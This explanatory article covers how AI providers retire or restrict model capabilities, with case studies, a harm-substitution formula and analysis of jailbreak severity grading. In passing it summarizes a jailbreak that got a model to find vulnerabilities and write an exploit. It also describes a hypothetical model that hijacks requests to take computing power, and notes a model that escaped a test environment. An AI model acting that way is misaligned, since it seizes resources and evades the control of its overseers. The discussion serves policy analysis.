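# Withdrawing or restricting AI capabilities after developers have built on them

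## How a provider can take back a capability

Many products with advanced AI run on another company's model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large models, keep them on computers they control and charge for each use. Other firms build code editors, chatbots and office tools on these models. The owner of a model can later retire it, remove one of its capabilities, forbid a use or cut off a customer, and products built on it then have to change or stop working.

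Several AI providers have withdrawn or restricted capabilities since 2020, or said they would. Amazon stopped police forces from using its face recognition. Microsoft retired software that guessed people's emotions from their faces. OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, a code editor, after SpaceX bought it. In June 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer on a few hours' notice or less. The burden a withdrawal imposes, whether it keeps the capability out of use, and whether a company's advance promise to make one is credible depend first on how the company supplies its model.

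### What happens when an application calls a model

The provider is the company that runs a model and sells access to it. A downstream developer is a person or firm whose product depends on that model, and end users are the people who use the product. The developer's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), an agreed format for sending requests over the internet and getting answers back.

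Anthropic's *API overview* describes how developers use its Claude models. The developer opens an account and creates a key, a secret string of characters that identifies the account. Each time the developer's product uses the model, it sends a message to a fixed web address with the key, the API version, the model's name and the text for the model to work on. The provider's computers check the key, run the model and return the result. A model run this way is called a hosted model, and the developer never holds a copy of it.

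Every request reaches the provider first, so the provider can refuse it on any ground it can detect. It can cut off one customer by rejecting that customer's API key. It can cap the number of requests per minute, as Anthropic does for every account, partly to prevent misuse and partly to ration capacity. It can also stop accepting a model's name. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a request to a retired Claude model returns a 404 error, the code a browser shows for a missing web page. The provider can also drop a single setting. A developer on the API version of October 21, 2026 who tries to adjust Claude's "temperature", which controls how random the answers are, gets an error instead of an answer.

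Developers depend on the provider of a hosted model in a way they don't with ordinary software. A programmer whose product relies on a library (a package of someone else's code) can keep using the old copy for as long as it runs. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026), a study of how open-source projects cope with model retirements, points out that nobody outside the company can keep a copy of a hosted model.

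Providers usually announce in advance that they will withdraw a capability. Deprecation is the announcement, shutdown is the point at which requests start to fail, and the notice period is the time between them. In a suspension, the provider cuts off access without notice but may restore it later. Gating is milder because users can still apply for access and use the capability once approved. A shutdown may not apply to every developer. For example, OpenAI tells developers that some of them may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date.

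Developers often get a model through a reseller such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose cloud services offer other companies' models. Whoever operates the service sets the retirement dates. Anthropic's schedule applies on the platforms it runs itself, while Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages have their own schedules. For example, Anthropic retired its Claude 3 Haiku model on April 20, 2026, but Google Cloud gave existing customers until August 23, according to its *Partner model deprecations*.

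An end user two steps away from the provider learns that a model is being retired only if the company in between passes on the news. Make, whose customers build automated workflows from other companies' services, warned them in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date unless they chose another model.

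Providers that also run a consumer app can withdraw a model from the app while keeping it available to developers through the API, or the reverse. OpenAI (2026) scheduled the removal of GPT-4o, an older model with devoted users, from ChatGPT for February 13, 2026, and made no change to the API at that time.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine what the model produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking its maker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of release arrangements: access through an API, API access that lets customers adjust the model, weights that anyone can download, and releases that also include the training code and data. A provider can shut off access through its API, but it can't stop people from running weights they have already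 downloaded. Models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, are called open-weight.

The maker of a closed model can tighten its filters, revoke access, monitor its use or shut the model down. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists these powers and calls open-weight releases irreversible because the maker gives up those powers. Theft of the weights has the same effect as publication, because the company can switch off its own copy but not a stolen one.

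A license does not let a provider take back a model whose weights are public. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that legal conditions offer little practical security after such a release, citing the alleged military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's license terms prohibited. One alleged breach is weak evidence for a general rule, but the conclusion hardly depends on it, because a license gives the developer grounds to sue without stopping the model from running. The same paper suggests that developers of the most capable models could let only vetted researchers download them. This would limit the number of copies, but the developer would still have no way to get one back.

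Cloud companies could still restrict some uses of open-weight models. Running a large model for many users takes a data center, and a handful of cloud companies own most of those. If they could work out who was running what, they could refuse to host a particular model or cut off a customer who was misusing one. This would affect a big commercial service, but not someone running a model at home on a few good graphics cards.

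A provider can bring back a hosted model after withdrawing it. In its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. Before that, OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored it after users objected.

### Five kinds of correction

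A provider can withdraw all or part of a capability, from all users or only some. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers how to do this when a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for example if it turns out after release to help people design pathogens. The paper argues that tests before release will miss some dangers, and that users keep finding ways to get more out of a model than its maker expected, for instance by connecting it to other tools. A company therefore needs ways to restrict a model that is already in use, and the paper describes five.

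1. Limits on particular users. The provider blocks certain people or groups, or admits only those on an approved list. OpenAI blocked users in Italy in 2023.
2. Limits on frequency of access. The provider caps how many prompts a customer can send in an hour, or how many applications can run on the model. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company restores an hourly cap after AI agents running on its model take part in a campaign to destabilize a small country.
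3. Removal of capabilities or features. The provider filters answers, shortens the text a model can take in, or ends fine-tuning (further training of a model for a particular task). OpenAI began closing its self-service fine-tuning to customers in May 2026.
4. Bans on uses. The provider forbids an application, usually a high-stakes one, and penalizes customers who break the rule. Amazon's moratorium on police use of face recognition was a ban of this sort.
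5. Full shutdown. The provider takes the whole model off the market, and in an extreme case cuts the power or destroys the files. Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up.

The categories overlap. Amazon's moratorium, for example, barred both a use and a class of customer. O'Brien and colleagues expect companies to combine the tools, so a provider might end fine-tuning for everyone except outside auditors. They favor a range of tools because some harm bystanders much more than others. A filter stops only the requests it catches, while a shutdown stops every application built on the model, including the harmless ones, and may send their developers to a competitor.

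The early shutdowns are poor guides to later ones because the products were not available long enough for anyone to depend on them. Microsoft took down Tay, a chatbot that users had taught to post abuse, within 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its Galactica demo after three days. O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to pull a model once many other products depended on it, as they now do on nearly every model that developers pay to use.

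"Deployment Corrections" recommends a four-stage procedure drawn from cybersecurity. In preparation, the company decides which dangers to look for, what evidence would trigger action and who has the authority to act. It also agrees on a fallback with customers in sensitive fields, which might be an older model, conventional software or a human operator. In monitoring and analysis, it watches how people use the model and separates real incidents from false alarms. In execution, it tells the authorities, restricts access and moves critical customers to their fallbacks. In recovery and follow-up, it repairs and retests the model or gives up on it, notifies and perhaps compensates customers, and tries to find out why earlier checks missed the problem.

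A provider can withdraw a capability much faster if it has prepared in advance. In another of the paper's scenarios, a model starts returning answers in the middle of the night that have nothing to do with users' questions. An automatic limit cuts off everyone but a short list of essential customers. By five in the morning the security team has concluded that something is hijacking requests, and its leader shuts the model down completely. The model itself turns out to be responsible, as it was taking computing power from other users. The chief executive was asleep, but the written plan allowed the security leader to order the shutdown. Without the plan, someone would have had to wake the chief executive and argue the case.

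O'Brien and colleagues concede that companies have reasons not to carry out such plans, including lost revenue and competition from rivals who take fewer precautions. They suggest binding commitments as one remedy.

### Why providers withdraw things

*Deployment corrections* starts from a provider that acts because it has found a danger in a capability. Many withdrawals have another cause, or several. A government or court may leave the provider no choice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreigners from the two Claude models, and Anthropic turned them off for everybody to comply. A provider may also withdraw a capability from a customer because the customer competes with it or belongs to a company that does.

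The most routine reason for withdrawing a model is cost. Each model that a provider keeps available ties up hardware and staff, and Anthropic says the expense is roughly proportional to the number of models it serves. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the cost and complexity of keeping models publicly available as the reason for retiring old ones. Sometimes hardly anyone still uses the old version. When OpenAI announced the end of its older embeddings models, which convert text into numbers for search, their replacement already handled 99.9% of embeddings traffic.

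Outsiders often can't tell which motive is at work. The developer gets an error message in every case, and the explanation comes from the company, which has the most to gain from a flattering one. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduce their lists of retirements by mentioning the launch of "safer and more capable" models, a phrase that combines safety with routine replacement. Anthropic adds further down that it retires models to free capacity. An OpenAI email about its 2026 retirements, which a developer reposted on the company's forum as *Deprecation notice*, mentions reliability and simpler model selection.

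A provider can also have more than one motive for withdrawing a capability. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI says it cannot be confident that SpaceX will respect its terms of service, because other companies of Elon Musk's have broken contracts. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, noted that Cursor was by then offering Grok 4.5, a model built with SpaceX's AI business. OpenAI could fear a breach of contract and also be glad to stop supplying a competitor.

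Google's removal of Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers, is even harder to interpret. Senator Marsha Blackburn's office complained in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (2025) that the model had invented criminal allegations against her. Google said it removed Gemma to prevent confusion, and VentureBeat reported that it kept the model in the API. These actions are equally consistent with Google's view that AI Studio is a tool for developers, not a place to ask factual questions, and with a wish to calm a senator while giving up little.

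Even when a provider withdraws a capability under a legal order, the reason for the order may be unclear. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specifics about its security concern. Anthropic inferred that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and disputed that the finding was serious. Outsiders knew that the law had compelled Anthropic to act, but they could not tell what the government feared or judge whether its concern was justified.

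How a provider withdraws a capability gives some evidence of its reason. A company that expects imminent harm is unlikely to give six months' notice, and one that only wants its hardware back has little reason to single out a customer. But this evidence is limited. For example, OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for "safety or compliance concerns", so a hurried retirement could be due to either.

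### The main cases, 2020 to 2026

The reasons in the table are the ones that the company gave, or the order it was obeying.

| Date | Withdrawal | Kind of correction | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 10, 2020 | Amazon barred police from using its face recognition for a year, and in May 2021 extended the ban indefinitely | Ban on a use | Time for Congress to pass rules |
| June 21, 2022 | Microsoft announced the end of emotion inference in its face service and began gating face recognition | Removal of a feature; limit on users | No scientific agreement on what emotions are; privacy |
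| March 31, 2023 | OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about a month, an example in O'Brien and colleagues | Limit on users | Order from Italy's privacy regulator |
| January 4, 2024 | OpenAI's deadline for leaving its older embeddings models | Full shutdown | A better and cheaper replacement |
| November 6, 2024 | Anthropic retired Claude 1 and Claude Instant | Full shutdown | Capacity for new models |
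| October 31, 2025 | Google said it would remove Gemma from AI Studio but keep it in the API, as VentureBeat reported | Removal from one channel | Preventing confusion |
| January 5, 2026 | Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 | Full shutdown | Cost and complexity |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI's date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Removal from one channel | Most users had moved to newer models |
| May 7, 2026 | OpenAI began closing self-service fine-tuning in stages | Removal of a feature | None on its deprecations page |
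| June 12, 2026 | Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers; both are active again | Full shutdown, temporary | US export-control directive |
| August 26, 2026 | OpenAI shut down the Assistants API, a tool for building AI assistants, after the year's notice that Kim records | Removal of a feature | A newer interface replaced it |
| August 28, 2026 | OpenAI gave Cursor notice, with a proposed cutoff of November 12 | Limit on one customer | Distrust of SpaceX's compliance |
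| October 23, 2026 | OpenAI's date for shutting down GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several other models, the largest such notice to that point by Kim's account | Full shutdown | Reliability and simpler model selection |

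## Deciding whether withdrawal would reduce the danger

When a provider withdraws a dangerous capability, some people misusing it give up and others get it elsewhere. Honest users lose it in either case. To decide whether withdrawal is worthwhile, the provider needs four estimates.

1. Expected harm (H). This is the damage people would do with the provider's model over some period, say a year, if nothing changed. The provider multiplies the probability of each kind of misuse by the damage it would cause and adds up the results.
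2. The share of that harm the provider can stop (e). It is high for the shutdown of a hosted model, lower for a filter or a ban on a use, and close to zero for an open-weight model already in circulation.
3. The share that moves elsewhere (s). This is the effect of substitution, a user's move to another source of the same capability. It counts harm and not people, so a criminal who switches to a weaker model and does half as much damage counts as half.
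4. The cost of disruption (D). Honest customers have to rewrite and retest their products, or do without.

The first three estimates give the benefit of withdrawing:

harm averted = H × e × (1 − s)

If the result is larger than D, withdrawal does more good than harm. H has to include damage that people could have done just as well with another model. A provider that leaves this damage out of H and also multiplies by (1 − s) counts substitution twice.

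### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A provider sells a model that is good at finding software flaws and expects criminals to do $50 million of damage with it in the next year. Shutting the model down would cost honest customers $12 million. If nobody could find a substitute, the shutdown would prevent $40 million of the damage, which is only 80% because some criminals already have the flaws they need. The decision would then be easy.

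| Share that moves elsewhere (s) | Harm averted | Harm averted minus disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $32 million | $20 million |
| 0.5 | $20 million | $8 million |
| 0.7 | $12 million | $0 |
| 0.9 | $4 million | −$8 million |
| 1.1 | −$4 million | −$16 million |

The break-even point is s = 1 − D / (H × e), which is 0.7 here. If s is 0.2, the shutdown would still be justified even if the provider had overestimated the damage by a factor of two. If s is 0.9, the expected damage would have to be $150 million to justify the same shutdown. As the last row shows, s can be greater than 1, because criminals who leave a model with filters for one without any may do more damage than before.

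A milder measure can make sense where a shutdown doesn't. Suppose a filter would stop 60% of the harm and cost honest customers $2 million in wrongly refused requests. At s = 0.9 it averts $3 million of harm, so it is still worth having.

Honest customers can also move to a rival model if it is just as good, which reduces D to the burden of switching. This doesn't cancel out the lost benefit of withdrawal, because honest customers face obstacles that criminals don't. A bank may need months of testing before it can change models, or may have a policy against Chinese ones, while a criminal has no such compliance requirements.

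Estimates of H are mostly guesswork for rare disasters. Evidence on s is easier to get, because the provider can test whether other models can do the same task.

### Anthropic's test of substitution

Anthropic ran such a test in June 2026, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended under the US government's order. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit it.

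According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including the company's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model Anthropic tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, including those three, GPT-5.4 and four older or smaller Claude models (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5).

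If that is right, s was close to 1 for everything in the Amazon report, and taking Fable 5 away from people who wanted those results would have prevented almost no harm.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because its two newest models were off the market and the comparison supported its case for bringing them back. It chose the models, judged the answers, and didn't publish success rates or the number of attempts. It also didn't say whether testers pointed the models at the right file or had them search a large program. A model may recognize a flaw in the first case and still miss it in the second.

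The comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers got out of the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model. No substitute for that capability existed in June. If the jailbreak could have given access to the full capability, s would have been far lower than the test implied. Anthropic replies that the technique exposed nothing unique to Mythos 5, and that by June 30 nobody had found a jailbreak that enabled a wide range of harmful behavior.

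Even so, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and acknowledged that it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Judging by Anthropic's own account of the substitutes, this inconvenienced honest users and prevented very little harm. The formula alone can't justify the classifier, though it may well have helped get Fable 5 back on sale.

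### Grading the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic argued that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is, and began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Once Fable 5 was back, Anthropic published a fuller draft that set out four criteria.

| Criterion | What a reviewer asks | The Amazon report |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Nowhere, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
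| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | A number of vulnerabilities, but only one exploit |
| Ease of weaponization | How little work and skill turns the technique into an attack? | Unclear, since Anthropic didn't publish how much effort it took |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker get hold of the technique? | Low, if the researchers kept it confidential |

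The reviewer adds the four scores to get a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The reviewer can then raise the level, for instance because no fix is expected, but can't lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the reviewer stops and rates it CJS-0. Anthropic's evidence suggests that the jailbreak that preceded the suspension of two models would be rated CJS-0.

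Capability gain corresponds roughly to (1 − s) in the formula. The other criteria relate to H, since a jailbreak that is broad, easy to use and easy to find will lead to more harm. Nothing in the scale corresponds to D. A high grade means a provider should act quickly, but it doesn't determine whether a filter would be enough or the provider must withdraw the whole model.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

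This design warrants caution because a company under a government order wrote a rule that would have cleared it, and the grade depends heavily on a comparison that the company is likely to run. If a reviewer gave the Amazon report even one point for capability gain, the other criteria would affect the grade again. The moving baseline is also a problem, because whenever a provider releases a model with a dangerous skill, jailbreaks that unlock the same skill in other companies' models are graded as less severe, even though their victims are no better off.

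The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, later proposed a rating system for jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that it would rate them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of CVSS, the standard scale for software flaws. These criteria closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft.

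### How soon open-weight models catch up

A rival's hosted model is a substitute only while the rival offers it. Once an open-weight model has a capability, however, s for that capability can't fall much again, because the model is a permanent substitute.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day that a publicly available closed model had reached its score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap had been 64 days on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organization that uses a different index, put the average lag since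 January 2026 at four months.

Raschka's figures also show that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Fable 5, less than five months after Anthropic first released Fable 5. Amazon Ergo, which roughly matches Fable 5, came out nearly six months after that release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have had equally good models in private earlier, but this hardly matters for a decision about withdrawal, because developers don't need to withdraw models they never released.

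General ability is only a rough guide to a particular danger. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models specifically on hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimates that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. Because Opus 4.6 was one of the models that reproduced the demonstration in the Amazon report, this result makes Anthropic's claim about substitutes easier to believe.

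Results on harder tasks were different that month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. In one test, models had to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20. On a simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of an attack's 32 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. If a provider had withdrawn one of those American models in July, s would have been high for simple vulnerability finding and much lower for complete attacks.

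By the end of the year, much of that difference had disappeared. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compared the two models on three new simulated networks. On a simulated small company's network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two (Faisal, *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, 2026). AISI had turned off Mythos 5's safeguards for the test, while Kimi ran as Moonshot sells it and refused nothing. Neither model got through the hardest network, although OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models did so in every run they completed.

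The networks had nobody defending them, and with so few attempts AISI couldn't rule out modest differences. It also didn't test exploit development, where Kimi K3 had been weakest in July. But on this evidence, if the government had kept Mythos 5 off the market permanently, it would have delayed attackers' access to comparable skill at breaking into networks by about five months.

A piece in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that it is already too late for such restrictions. It agrees with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, that nobody can now confine AI's offensive skills to well-meaning users. This is hard to dispute for skills that open-weight models already have, but it doesn't follow for skills that only the newest closed models have, such as breaking into AISI's hardest network.

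### Moonshot's removal of hacking data

The developer of an open-weight model has to restrict it before release or not at all. Moonshot tried to do so with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model had become steadily better at hacking as a side effect of training. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in its reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

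Moonshot compared the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a version trained on all the data. The company's own test uses real, recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and gives a model three tries to turn each one into a working attack. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
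| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the hacking material | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The formula can estimate what this achieved if benchmark points can stand in for harm. Moonshot removed 9.5 points out of 90.5, so e is about 0.1. A user who switches to DeepSeek's model gets back 4.7 of the 9.5 points, so s is about 0.5. Moonshot would have averted around 5% of the harm. The estimate is crude, because solving a few more tasks in a test needn't mean proportionally more damage, and all the scores are Moonshot's own. Still, the released model was far better at this than its predecessor, and the cut was small compared with the improvement.

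The cut may still have been worth making, since 5% of a large harm can outweigh a small loss. Moonshot argued that open models also help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review, but it published no estimate of what those teams lost through the cut.

### Reasons to withdraw when substitutes exist

Delay is the best of these reasons. If a substitute takes a few months to arrive, s is low until then, and AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders. In the invented example, suppose there is no substitute for three months and a perfect one afterwards. The shutdown averts $10 million of harm in those three months and nothing later. Over a full year it costs honest customers $12 million, so it isn't worthwhile. If the provider restores the model after three months, and the costs build up evenly, customers lose only $3 million and the shutdown is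 worthwhile. In practice customers bear much of the cost at the start, when they rewrite their products, so the gain would be smaller. A provider that withdraws a capability to gain time should still plan to reconsider when substitutes arrive.

The time gained by withdrawing a capability helps only if defenders use it. In August 2026, more than 100 signatories backed an open letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks, as CBS News (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. An organization that takes months to install updates would gain little from a three-month delay. Withdrawal gains no time at all if weaker models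 can already do the same thing, as Anthropic found with the Amazon report.

Some people won't bother with a substitute that is harder to run, which might also keep s down. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that, besides the weights of a large model, an attacker needs a great deal of computing power and software that lets the model use tools. This would stop many amateurs from running one themselves, but they can use one through an API instead. Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro this way, and Faisal put the cost of each successful attack in AISI's tests at about $42. Price is also no reason for attackers to stay with closed models, since AISI estimated in July that a long hacking run cost $85 on Claude Opus 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

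Monitoring is a reason to restrict a hosted model rather than shut it down. After a shutdown, the provider can no longer monitor the people who were misusing the model, and no one can monitor those who switch to an open-weight model on their own machines. Anthropic partly avoids this problem with Fable 5 by having the older Opus 4.8 answer requests that the classifier blocks, which keeps users on a service where the company can look for patterns of misuse.

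The remaining argument is that one company's restraint sets an example to its rivals. This matters because the share of harm a company can prevent by withdrawing a model depends on what its rivals sell. Suppose two providers offer equally capable models, and 90% of the harm would move from one to the other if only one withdrew. In the invented example, each provider, deciding separately, would keep its model available. If both withdrew together and only 30% of the harm moved to open-weight models, each would avert $28 million in harm at a cost of $12 million.

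There is little evidence that companies follow each other's example. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company's own safety policy required the slowdown, so OpenAI would presumably have acted whatever its competitors did. Moonshot also had its own reasons, because it was under pressure from Washington and Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny for escaping from a test environment.

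Companies compare their models with each other's when they decide what to release, and the comparison can favor release or restraint. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) supported the release of OpenAI's gpt-oss models partly because they were level with, or marginally above, existing open models on tests of biological risk. If every developer may go marginally above the last one, the level keeps rising even though no single release raises it much. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* applies a similar test to the company's Inkling models, but treats it as insufficient by itself.

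Maier reports that Moonshot's rule is that its open weights shouldn't exceed what AI can already do in hacking. The company says K3.1 Pro is less capable than closed models that have been public for at least three months. Under such a rule, Moonshot can publish something nearly as capable a few months after each release by a leading company. If the leading companies held a capability back, Moonshot would have to hold it back too, although outsiders can't check its internal test to confirm that it has followed the rule.

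## Retiring emotion inference and restricting face recognition at Microsoft

On June 21, 2022, Microsoft announced that it would withdraw software that guessed people's emotions from photographs of their faces, and that customers would need its approval to use face recognition. Both capabilities were part of Azure Face, a hosted service that other companies build into their products. Emotion inference can do damage when an ordinary customer uses it as sold, for example to reject a job applicant whom the software rates as angry. The harm Microsoft worried about therefore differed from the hacking that Anthropic and Moonshot tried to limit, which does damage when criminals get hold of a model.

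### What Microsoft withdrew and when

Developers send Azure Face a photograph and a list of attributes to estimate, and the service returns the position of each face and a value for each attribute. According to Microsoft's release notes, the company added emotion in March 2017, added hair and makeup two months later, and improved its gender estimates in 2018. Developers had more than five years to build on the emotion estimates before Microsoft retired them.

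Face recognition, by contrast, converts a face into a template, a set of numbers that represents it, and compares templates. Verification compares two faces, such as a selfie and the photo on an identity card. Identification looks for one face among many, as when a camera at an office door might check a face against a list of employees. Fortune (2022) reported that Uber was using Microsoft's technology to check that the person driving matched the account on file.

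Microsoft's announcement retired the estimates and gated recognition on the same timetable.

| Capability | New customers, from June 21, 2022 | Existing customers, after June 30, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates of emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| Face identification and verification | Only with approval | Only with approval |
| Celebrity recognition in images and videos | Only with approval | Only with approval |
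| Face detection: position, head angle, glasses, blur, lighting | Open | Open |

Microsoft's customer notice *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022) added two voice products to the list of gated services. Custom Neural Voice makes a synthetic copy of a person's voice, and Speaker Recognition tells people apart by how they sound. Microsoft had already been vetting customers for both and asked those it had approved to register again.

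Closing a capability to new customers first limits the disruption of withdrawing it, because the number of products that depend on it stops growing while developers rewrite the existing ones. Existing customers had a year and nine days' notice, but developers still planning a product in June 2022 had none. The detailed customer notice is dated July 15, more than three weeks after the service closed to new customers.

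Microsoft also retired the Snapshot API, which it had introduced in January 2019 so that customers could move face data from one Azure subscription to another. It gave no reason in its notice. The change made it harder for an approved customer to give a database of faces to somebody else. It also affected customers who missed the June 2023 deadline and later changed subscriptions. Microsoft doesn't keep the photographs it uses to make its numerical face templates, and nobody can reconstruct them from the templates, so these customers would need a picture of every enrolled person again. Some customers had to move anyway, because Microsoft was closing Azure Face in one of its American data-center regions and had set them the same deadline.

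### The scientific case against emotion inference

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, explained the decision as part of a new internal rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, which requires products to be fit for their purpose. According to Microsoft (2022), experts inside and outside the company saw no scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, doubted that inferences would carry over between uses, regions and groups of people, and thought this kind of capability raised heightened privacy concerns. The product team added that customers could use the estimates to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services.

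These reasons don't support all seven retirements equally. A beard is visible in a photograph and nobody disputes what one is, so only the risk of misuse can justify withdrawing the facial hair estimate. Emotion inference, by contrast, is meant to detect something that the photograph may not show.

*Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* tested whether particular emotions go with particular facial movements. Actors posed for photographs in response to detailed scenarios, and researchers coded the facial movements in each photograph. Of 13 categories of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate reliability and specificity. For the other ten, the movements varied too much, or overlapped too much with those for other emotions, to identify the emotion. Viewers also judged the photographs differently once they knew the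 scenario. But the actors were performing, and people's facial movements may be more or less consistent when they really feel an emotion.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* describes a larger experiment, which found more regularity in the natural reactions of people in North America, Europe and Japan to 2,185 videos. The average expression a video produced was a very good predictor of the average feeling viewers reported, and facial movements had largely the same meaning in each culture. Individuals still varied a great deal, and many expressions were subtler in Japan.

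The two results are compatible. If a thousand people watch a sad film, their individual habits of expression mostly cancel out, and the average face may reveal a lot about the average feeling. Azure Face rated one person in one photograph, so that person's habits could not be averaged out. The larger study might support a tool for measuring how an audience reacts to an advertisement, but it gives little support to one for judging a job applicant. The study also illustrates Microsoft's worry about regions, since software tuned to American faces could easily underrate how strongly a Japanese person feels.

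High accuracy on a test wouldn't show that a program can infer emotion either. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, argue that researchers have confused how accurately observers read what a person feels with how observers respond to the look of a face, whatever the person feels. Research has traditionally relied on posed pictures. A program trained on such pictures can agree closely with the people who labeled them and still be wrong about what the people pictured felt.

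Microsoft may also deserve less credit for giving up the product because it worked poorly. In *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* (2022), McStay, who studies emotional AI, suspected an "easy win" and asked why a company would keep selling something that doesn't work and damages its reputation. Campaigners were already attacking other companies over the technology. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft doesn't want AI recognizing your emotions anymore*, Fight for the Future had written to Zoom a month earlier to demand that it stop developing emotion tracking.

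If McStay is right, the withdrawal did customers little harm, because the scores they lost didn't measure what they thought they were buying. They still had to remove those scores from their products. The case would then also be weak evidence that Microsoft would withdraw a capability that worked well and made money.

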